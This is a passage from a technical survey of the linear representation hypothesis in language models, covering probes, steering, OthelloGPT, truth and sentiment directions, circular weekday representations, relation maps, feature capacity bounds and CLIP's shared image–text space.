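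Multiplying by the inverse covariance, or whitening, adds to the effect because it spreads the vectors out as evenly as possible. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put all the output vectors exactly at right angles. In that case, if six tokens were split into two made-up categories, a, b, c and d, e, f, the difference between the categories, a + b + c − d − e − f, would be at right angles to a − b, even though the categories mean nothing. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so this holds only approximately, but Golechha and colleagues found the same pattern for categories of random objects and for untrained output vectors. They also found that words for joy looked unrelated to sadness under this measure, although one would expect them to be opposites.

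A near-zero inner product therefore needs to be compared with the value for random concepts. The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which uses near-zero causal inner products as a sign that concepts are separable across languages. Unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are also often almost at right angles even under the ordinary dot product, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical explanation of why.

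The objection does not affect all of the evidence from Park and colleagues. They compared the word pairs with random pairs, and they measured the change from "king" to "queen" in the model's output rather than from angles. It is less clear that the causal inner product improves on simpler choices. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether whitening helps to carry concepts from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the directions picked out by whitening were not measurably better than randomised directions with the same spread.

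### Making the claim specific

Lee and colleagues argue that the question of whether the hypothesis is true has no answer until one fixes four things: the model, the place in the model where one reads the activation, the concept, and the data. They also separate two claims about that setting. The claim about formation is that some linear function of the activation predicts the concept well enough:

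average loss of (Wh + b) on the data ≤ ε

Here W and b are the weights and constants of a probe, the loss measures its mistakes, and ε is the acceptable level of error. For example, an experiment could disprove the claim that a linear probe on layer 15 of a certain model can tell true from false statements about cities with less than 5% error. The claim about use is that a specified change to the representation changes the model's output as a change in the concept should.

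Specifying the layer matters because the proofs by Park and colleagues apply only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem. The proofs therefore don't justify using linear probes on middle layers, though researchers often cite them to do so.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a claim that a model represents a concept as a direction should state which representations count as the same. Multiplying all activations by an invertible matrix A and adjusting the next layer to compensate leaves the network's function unchanged. A vector v added to an activation becomes Av, but a probe's weight vector w has to become A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w, to give the same readings.

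For example, let v and w both be (1, 1), and let A multiply the first entry by 10. Then v becomes (10, 1) and w becomes (0.1, 1). Their dot product, which is how much adding v changes the probe's reading, stays at 2, but their cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 0.2. Anyone who reports that a probe and a steering vector point in similar directions is therefore assuming that A is more than a change of description. Yao and colleagues accept that such a similarity can be a fact about one trained network, but say that researchers should check whether it recurs in other training runs before claiming anything more general.

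In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that the direction in which a network stores a concept and the direction that best reads it can be almost at right angles. They also prove that the two directions must be close if both vectors have lengths near 1. Researchers who report a "concept direction" should therefore state whether the vector is for reading the concept or changing it.

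### How to test for a concept direction

A typical test has six steps:

1. Choose a model, a layer and a token position, and define the concept.
2. Collect contrasting examples that differ in the concept and as little else as possible.
3. Record the activations and compute a direction, either as a difference of means or by training a probe.
4. Measure how well the direction classifies examples that played no part in computing it, including examples on other subjects or in other formats.
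5. Compare the result with control labels, an untrained network and simple guesses.
6. Move activations along the direction and check whether the output changes as it should.

Park and colleagues use single words as contrasting examples, but many concepts have no suitable word pairs. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Word pairs can also be ambiguous, as "king" and "queen" were for word vectors. Nguyen and Leng use pairs of contrasting prompts instead. They subtract the activation for one prompt in each pair from the activation for the other, scale every difference to the same length so that a few large ones don't dominate the result, and add them up.

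The simplest direction is the difference of means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation of the examples with the concept and μ⁻ the average of those without it. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which trains a probe to give the correct labels the highest possible probability. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the two can differ. Suppose a true statement adds (1, 0) to the activation and a false one subtracts it, while some unrelated property adds a varying amount of (1, 1). If that amount has the same average in both groups, the difference of means is (2, 0), which points in the direction of truth. Logistic regression will tend towards (1, −1), because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero, so the unrelated property doesn't affect the probe's output.

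The vector (1, −1) classifies statements better than the difference of means, but is worse for changing how the model represents their truth. It equals 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to an activation increases truth and also reduces the unrelated property. Adding the difference of means changes only truth, but when it is used as a probe, its output also depends on the unrelated property. Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse covariance of the activations within each group corrects it for classification. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and equal covariance in both groups, the result is the direction that logistic regression finds.

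Controls are necessary because a probe may have thousands of weights and can learn a task by itself. Lee and colleagues describe the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. In a control task, the researcher gives each word a fixed random label and trains a second probe to predict these labels. The original probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones. If the original probe gets 97% and the second gets 92%, the selectivity is only five points, and most of the original probe's success may come from memorising words.

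### Why a good probe score does not show use

A probe's score does not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads, because the probe's training does not involve the network's later steps. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first for sentiment and the second for the length of the text, and the later steps use only the first. A probe could read the length perfectly from the second entry, even though changing that entry would have no effect on the output.

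A probe may also detect something other than the concept it is meant to detect, often because concepts occur together, as French and maleness did in the earlier example. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) notes that correlated features carry information about a concept even if the network has a separate subspace for that concept. In that study, interventions controlled whether two language models wrote singular or plural verbs in English, but failed to control grammatical gender in French.

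Steering, the last step of the test, directly tests whether the model uses the direction. However, the added vector may change several concepts at once or push activations into a range that never occurs in practice. The section "Checking by intervention that the classifier uses the concepts" covers the same problems for image and text classifiers.

### Whose pieces are on the board

The best-known tests date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now several generations old. The first used Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Non-linear probes could read the state of the board from the model's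 activations, but linear probes did poorly, which looked like a clear counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model with different labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the accuracy at the first of the eight layers they probed and at the best one:

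| Probe | Labels | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing each square's most likely state at each point in the game gives 61.8%, and linear probes on an untrained model reached at most 37%. The 75% score was therefore a modest gain over guessing, while the score for "mine" and "yours" was close to perfect.

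To explain the difference, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × p = +1. If the model represents m as a direction, the direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next. No linear function of m and p equals their product, but a non-linear probe can compute it. The model's representation stayed the same when the researchers changed their definition of the concept.

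Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model used these directions. In 1,000 positions, they tried to change the owner of one disc by adding a vector to the activations, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the vector reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.72 to 0.10. The more complicated method of Li and colleagues, which adjusted the activations in many small steps, left 0.12. When Nanda and colleagues used the "empty" direction to erase a disc, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

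The model probably doesn't choose moves using only its representation of the board. Late in the game, it often represented the right moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are left. Steering still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), also reports 90.8% to 99.5% accuracy for "mine" and "yours", depending on the layer, and finds that linear probes succeed even in a single-layer model.

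### True and false statements

Truth is harder to isolate because true sentences are often also the most predictable. Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements in fixed formats, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and added versions with "not". For statements about cities without "not", the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement was 0.85. For the negated statements it was −0.63, since the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe that only detects predictable text should therefore fail on negated statements.

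The researchers first had to find where the model might represent truth. They saved the activations for the statement that Toronto is in Canada, then copied them one at a time into a run with the statement that Chicago is in Canada. Some copies changed the model's verdict from false to true, including those at the statement's last word and full stop. They used these two positions in the rest of the study.

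In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, both types of statement shared one direction. Probes trained only on these number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words in both models. This transfer is good evidence that the probes did not depend on the wording or topic of their training data. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance at detecting truth on some of the datasets where truth and probability diverged.

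For the intervention, they gave the model a few labelled examples and then a new statement about a Spanish word, and shifted the activations along a probe's direction. A score of 0 means that this had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as real ones, or the reverse. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the results included:

| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
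|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The difference of means had much larger effects than logistic regression, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The difference in effects was smaller in the largest model. The last row of the table gives a reason for caution about steering, since a direction for likely text also changed many of the model's judgments of what was true. This may be because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. A fairer test of the direction would use statements whose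 truth and probability diverge.

Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from related concepts such as "commonly believed". The direction they found separates true from false statements of this kind, but it may not detect a false statement that most people believe.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a direction could arise from predicting text. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that recognises falsehood early in a passage can predict the rest better. A toy model with one layer memorised individual facts within a few steps, and much later learned to separate true from false linearly. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this explanation.

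### Places, dates and sentiment

The concepts in the previous examples have two or three values, but location and time are continuous. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed names such as "Los Angeles" and "Cleopatra" to LLaMA-2 models and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. They also trained non-linear probes, which should do better if the information is present in a non-linear form. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model were:

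| Names | R², linear probe | R², non-linear probe | Ranking error | Ranking error, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
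| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so most of the information they found was also available to a linear probe. But this does not show that the model has directions for latitude and longitude. It might only represent which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could then estimate a place's latitude by multiplying the activation along each direction by that country's average latitude and adding up the results. In that case, the countries' coordinates would be in the probe's weights instead of the model.

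To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out one block, such as a country, state, century or decade, then tested them on that block. For each name, the ranking error in the table is the share of names whose predictions are closer to that name's correct answer than its own prediction is. Random predictions would give 0.5. Leaving out a block raised the error considerably for places, though it stayed below 0.5, and barely raised it for dates. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from other countries but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model could also have directions for regions that cross national borders.

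*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data to fit curves and surfaces, as well as straight lines, to the representations of time and space in LLaMA-2 7B. A linear probe can perform well even when the representation is curved, as the next section discusses.

The main evidence that language models represent sentiment as a direction comes from removing that direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction with positive sentiment at one end and negative at the other. When they removed it from the activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on a standard set of film reviews. For example, if guessing gives 50% accuracy, a model with 90% accuracy would fall to about 60%. Removing the direction only at commas lost 36% of that above-chance accuracy. Commas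 have no sentiment of their own, so the model evidently uses them to store a summary of the preceding words. A test limited to emotional words such as "awful" would miss this.

### Tests on newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover a wider range of concepts and models. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, though the objection about right angles applies to much of this geometry. Lee and colleagues also describe work by Agarwal, Navani and Barez (2025) on hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. In a 28-layer model, linear probes and steering both worked best at layer 15.

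Researchers have also recently studied why only some concepts have linear representations. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear function could turn the activation for a subject, such as a country, into the activation for a related object, such as its capital. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text. It failed for relations whose subjects and objects occur together less often, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models can answer correctly for both kinds of relation, so a model can evidently store a fact without representing the relation linearly. The link between frequency and linear representation is a correlation, and it remains unclear whether frequency is the cause.

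In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested three newer language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). They trained linear probes on the activation at the full stop of sentences like "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. The probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy in all three models. They also measured how consistently the same change to a sentence shifted its embedding in ModernBERT, a text-embedding model. When they changed the subject in the same way in different sentences, the shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

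Treating an activation as a plain sum of word concepts is also a problem for these sentences, because the vectors for "actor", "see" and "chef" have the same sum whether the actor sees the chef or the chef sees the actor. Zhang and McCoy therefore propose that models combine each word with its role before adding up the results. In the simplest version, the model multiplies every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the role's vector. A linear probe can still recover the word in a given role, because separating the word from the role is a linear operation. The model then has a direction for "actor as subject" instead of "actor", so an analyst who looked for a single "actor" direction could miss part of what the model represents.

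## When a concept is not a single direction, and why many are

Some concepts need more than one direction. The best-known example is the day of the week, which several language models represent as seven points around a circle. Some models also arrange numbers in a spiral, and small recurrent networks can store a word's position in the length of a vector. The arithmetic of concept contributions needs only a small change to handle a circle, but it fails for a concept stored as a length. Existing theories of why single directions are so common cover only the last layer of a language model.

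### Days of the week on a circle

A single direction puts the values of a concept in a line. This suits loudness, but on a line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends are consecutive days. A circle avoids the problem. If Monday is day 0, day k can have the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

This puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Both coordinates are needed because Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate.

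Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could rebuild a circle from very few vectors, but it would then need two at once for most points. The penalty on active entries encourages it to learn many similar vectors spread around the circle instead. The researchers therefore grouped learned features whose vectors had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

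A plot can look two-dimensional because it combines two separate concepts. Engels and colleagues call a representation reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or that do not occur together, like breeds of dog. A full circle does not split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have a second coordinate of 0, so the coordinates are not independent, and both are nonzero at most points. This is true after any rotation, since a circle looks the same from every angle. When the researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on these criteria, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They are unsure why they found so few other interpretable examples.

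To find out whether models use the circle, they gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, although it has the circle too. The intervention on the two larger models had five steps:

1. Record the activations at the word for the day and reduce them to their five main directions of variation.
2. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into its day's point on the circle.
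3. Replace that point with the point for another day, for example Thursday instead of Monday.
4. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, to remove other traces of the original day.
5. Measure how far the logits shift from the original answer to the answer for the new day.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

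### What models do with the circle

On a circle of weekdays, adding two days means turning two sevenths of a full rotation, and small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic use circles to compute the answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into an addition prompt, the model usually gave the sum, 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a month prompt, the model answered "February". The model combined the two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appeared only at layers 22 to 25.

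These results are compatible with the intervention, because the model can read the starting day from a circle and then compute the sum another way. But, at least for this model, they are evidence against the stronger claim by Engels and colleagues that circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks.

It is also doubtful that positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if these positions represented the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next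 day changed the model's prediction of when a train would leave by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by more than an hour.

Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." These moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than to a point between the two days. When they steered the activation around the circle from an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The weekday circle is therefore better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days are discrete, so this may not apply to circles for continuous concepts such as colour.

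### What a circle refutes

A circle refutes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis if "direction" means a single line for each concept. However, the hypothesis often includes a second claim, that an activation is a sum of a few separate parts. Engels and colleagues keep this claim and allow each part to have several dimensions:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₖfₖ

For the day of the week, f would be the two coordinates on the circle, and the matrix V would contain the two vectors that span its plane. The part's contribution to a logit is then w·(Vf), which is still a single number, so an explanation can include "day of the week" as one concept. With a sparse autoencoder, the same concept may instead be spread over many learned features with similar vectors.

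A linear probe for one day does not reveal the circle. The dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Monday. The steps between days are more informative, because moving forward two days adds a different vector depending on the starting day. Going from Monday to Wednesday adds (−1.22, 0.97), while going from Tuesday to Thursday adds (−1.52, −0.35). If the same change in a concept keeps producing different vectors, it is worth averaging the activations for each value of the concept and plotting the averages.

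### Spirals, curves and lengths

According to Lee and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral. A spiral turns in a circle while moving steadily along an axis. If each turn covers ten numbers, the angle gives the last digit, so 14 and 24 have the same angle but different positions along the axis. Models combine several such circles. Feucht and colleagues found circles in Llama-3.1-8B that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 2 numbers distinguishes odd from even.

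Circles can arise from simple statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mostly on the time between them. In a table of these values, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place. The main patterns in such a table are waves. The slowest two, a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year, give the coordinates of a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it. The researchers found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. A circle therefore does not show that a model has learned to do calendar arithmetic. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including one that would explain why language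 models represent objects in the night sky on a sphere.

For sequences that do not repeat, such as historical years, the same theory predicts an open curve. A linear probe can still recover the year by adding up several waves, and each extra wave makes the estimate more precise. Over a short range, even one wave can be enough. For example, for points on an arc of a circle from −45 to 45 degrees, height explains more than 99% of the variance in the angle. So the high R² that Gurnee and Tegmark obtained for dates is also compatible with a curve.

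A more serious exception is a concept stored in the length of a vector instead of its direction. Lee and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who found this in gated recurrent units, small networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep updating a single vector. These networks stored the positions of tokens in concentric layers, like an onion, so the position depended on the vector's length. Suppose that token A is (1, 0) in the first position and (0.1, 0) in the second, while token B is (−1, 0) and (−0.1, 0). A linear probe that gives A a higher score in the first position than in the second must do the opposite for B, so no linear probe can separate the two positions for both tokens. A non-linear probe could do so by measuring the length. There is also no fixed concept direction for "first position", so the formula for concept contributions does not apply. It is unclear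 how much this matters for current language models, which have a different architecture.

### Relations as linear maps

A concept direction adds the same vector to every activation, which is too simple for many relations. The step from Miles Davis to the trumpet is unlikely to be the same as the step from another musician to the piano. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether a language model's computation for a relation is approximately a linear map,

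o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the activation for the subject, o is the activation from which the model predicts the object, and the matrix W and vector b are the same for all pairs. If W leaves every vector unchanged, this reduces to adding a fixed direction b. Turning by two days on the weekday circle is also a linear map, even though it adds a different vector to each day. To estimate W, Hernandez and colleagues measured how small changes in each entry of s affected each entry of o, and averaged the results over several examples.

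The approximation was good for some relations but poor for others on which the models also gave correct answers. Merullo and colleagues later linked this difference to how often the paired terms occur together in the training text.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, applied this method to hierarchies, such as one in which Tokyo is part of Japan and Japan is part of Eastern Asia. They fitted a map from each item to the category above it, then approximately inverted the map to get a direction for each category, such as "part of Japan". They tested the directions on branches of the hierarchy not used for fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right category in 75% of cases, against 40% for a simple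 average of each category's members. When the researchers subtracted the direction for the right category and added the direction for another, the model preferred the new category in 56% of cases, but almost never did so with random directions of the same length.

Reading and steering often gave different results, as this selection shows:

| Model | Places, read correctly | Places, steered | Organisms, read correctly | Organisms, steered |
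|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 63% | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 65% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 55% | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76% | 55% | 80% | 12% |

For organisms, the directions from Qwen3 14B worked about as well for reading categories as those from Llama 3.1 8B, but steering with them had little effect on the output. Similarly, maps fitted on one subject could often be used to read categories from another, but rarely to steer them.

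Some edits also changed categories higher in the hierarchy. When Sakata and colleagues changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco in Llama 3.1 8B, the model also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. In comparable tests on places, where all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. Since the continent changed about twice as often as the country, the model evidently doesn't derive the continent strictly from the country.

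### Why so many concepts are directions

One explanation of the directions in language models starts from the softmax. As the previous section showed, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are h·(u(queen) − u(king)), where u stands for output vectors. Suppose that evidence for a female subject always affects the odds of "queen" over "king" and of "woman" over "man" equally. Then

h·(u(queen) − u(king)) = h·(u(woman) − u(man))

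for every final activation h. If the activations vary in all dimensions, the two differences must be the same vector. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, develop a more general argument of this kind. They also rely on the tendency of gradient descent, the step-by-step method used in training, to favour some solutions over others that predict equally well. They assume that text comes from hidden yes-or-no concepts and that one could recover these concepts exactly from the text.

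Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement of exact recovery. Their result concerns identifiability, which means that the data and the training task determine the representation except for a linear transformation. They derive

h ≈ A·(log p(c₁|x), …, log p(cₗ|x)) + b

where each cᵢ is one possible combination of values for all the hidden concepts, p(cᵢ|x) is its probability given the text x, and A and b are fixed. If two texts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, their activations then differ along a fixed direction. The proof assumes that concepts are discrete, that the text almost determines them, and that the model predicts the next token perfectly. It also needs a set of tokens with varied output vectors, none of which changes the probabilities of the concepts much by itself.

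The experimental support for this theory is weak. Liu and colleagues compared concept directions with probe weights for 27 concepts and found that each probe matched its own concept and not the others. But they computed the directions and trained the probes on the same word pairs, so a match was likely. The lack of match with other concepts was also to be expected, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles.

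In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) use a table recording only whether each word ever follows each context. They show that training makes word and context vectors reproduce the main patterns in this table, starting with the strongest. In a toy dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the first pattern separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. Recognising a mammal therefore required two directions, one for "animal" and one for "mammal rather than other animal". The analysis assumes that the network's architecture doesn't restrict the vector for each context, and that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words, whereas real language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens.

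### The puzzle of the middle layers

These theories all concern the final activation, but in experiments on sentiment, political views and several other concepts, linear probes and steering worked best in the middle layers. Probes for places and dates stop improving in accuracy about halfway through the network. Lee and colleagues add that researchers have most often found spirals and other non-linear representations in the last layer, where the theories predict directions.

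Middle layers may provide better representations in general, and Lee and colleagues cite work that explains this with information theory and geometry. That work does not explain why representations in middle layers are more often linear. Another suggestion is that networks tend to learn representations that the next layer can read with little computation. This would apply to every middle layer because each layer starts with linear functions. Lee and colleagues call this suggestion largely speculative.

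### How many concepts fit in a layer

Even if every concept had a direction, it would remain to be shown that enough of them fit. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates two requirements. Linear storage means that the activation is a sum of one vector per concept, multiplied by that concept's strength. Linear readout means that a dot product with a probe vector recovers each strength with an error below some limit ε. Suppose that there are m concepts, of which at most k are present at once. The number of dimensions required then grows as follows:

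| Requirement | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Linear storage, any method of readout | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear storage and linear readout | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

These expressions leave out constant factors, which depend on ε in the second row. For a fixed k, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in both cases. But if the number of concepts present doubles, the best non-linear readout needs roughly twice as many dimensions, and a linear one needs roughly four times as many.

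The k² comes from interference. If every pair of concept directions has an overlap of at most μ, then k concepts can add an error of up to kμ to the reading of another concept, so keeping the error within ε requires μ to be at most ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions achieve this if d is about 4 log m/μ², which equals 4k² log m/ε². For a million concepts and an error below 0.5, that is about 5,500 dimensions if at most five concepts are present, and about 22,000 if at most ten are. These figures assume the worst case, where all the interference has the same sign.

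Adding a constant and a simple non-linear step to each probe, as a network's next layer does, barely changes the worst-case requirement. Shi and colleagues found a large benefit from setting negative values to zero, but the two results are compatible because they measured the average error for concepts that rarely occur together.

The bounds also do not require the directions of different concepts to be nearly at right angles. If a network stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover both strengths exactly, because each probe is at right angles to the other concept's vector. A small angle between two concept directions therefore does not prove that the network fails to distinguish the concepts.

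## Testing for concept directions shared by images and text

CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in one space, so a direction found in text, such as the one for "dog", might also represent the same concept in photographs. This requires image and text embeddings to be sums of concept vectors, and each concept to have the same direction in both. Such sums approximate CLIP's embeddings fairly well, but a sum does not record which attribute belongs to which object. The evidence for shared directions is more mixed. Images and texts occupy separate regions of the space, and directions computed from images often only partly match those computed from texts. Still, adding a direction from text can change how several recent models describe or generate images.

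### What a shared space requires

Let h be the embedding of an image and h′ the embedding of its caption:

h = m + c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ + e

h′ = m′ + c₁v′₁ + … + cₖv′ₖ + e′

Here m is a fixed offset for all images and m′ is a fixed offset for all texts. Concepts combine additively if the errors e and e′ are small. Directions are shared if vᵢ and v′ᵢ point the same way for every concept i. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, if the text directions were a rotated copy of the image directions, both kinds of embedding could be perfectly additive, but the text vector for "dog" would be useless for finding dogs in photographs.

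CLIP's training only rewards matched images and captions for being closer than mismatched ones, so it does not directly demand either property.

### Combining two images or two texts

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, ran a simple check of additivity before using CLIP to describe images as short lists of concepts. They placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter. For texts, they appended one to the other. They then looked for the two weights that brought the weighted sum of the separate embeddings closest to the joint embedding. The averages were:

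| Inputs | Weight of first | Weight of second | Cosine similarity to joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The joint embedding is therefore roughly the average of the two parts. The cosines are more informative than the weights, because the procedure finds a best pair of weights for any three vectors, even unrelated ones. A cosine of 0.76 is an angle of about 40 degrees, so the sum accounts for 58% of the joint embedding's squared length. For captions, the angle is 28 degrees and the share is 77%.

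Some of this agreement would occur even for unrelated images, because CLIP's image embeddings all point in broadly similar directions. If every pair of images had a cosine similarity of 0.5, combining two of them with weights of 0.33 each would approximate an unrelated third, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. The check also combines whole images instead of varying one concept at a time. Bhalla and colleagues call it preliminary evidence from a toy setting, which seems right.

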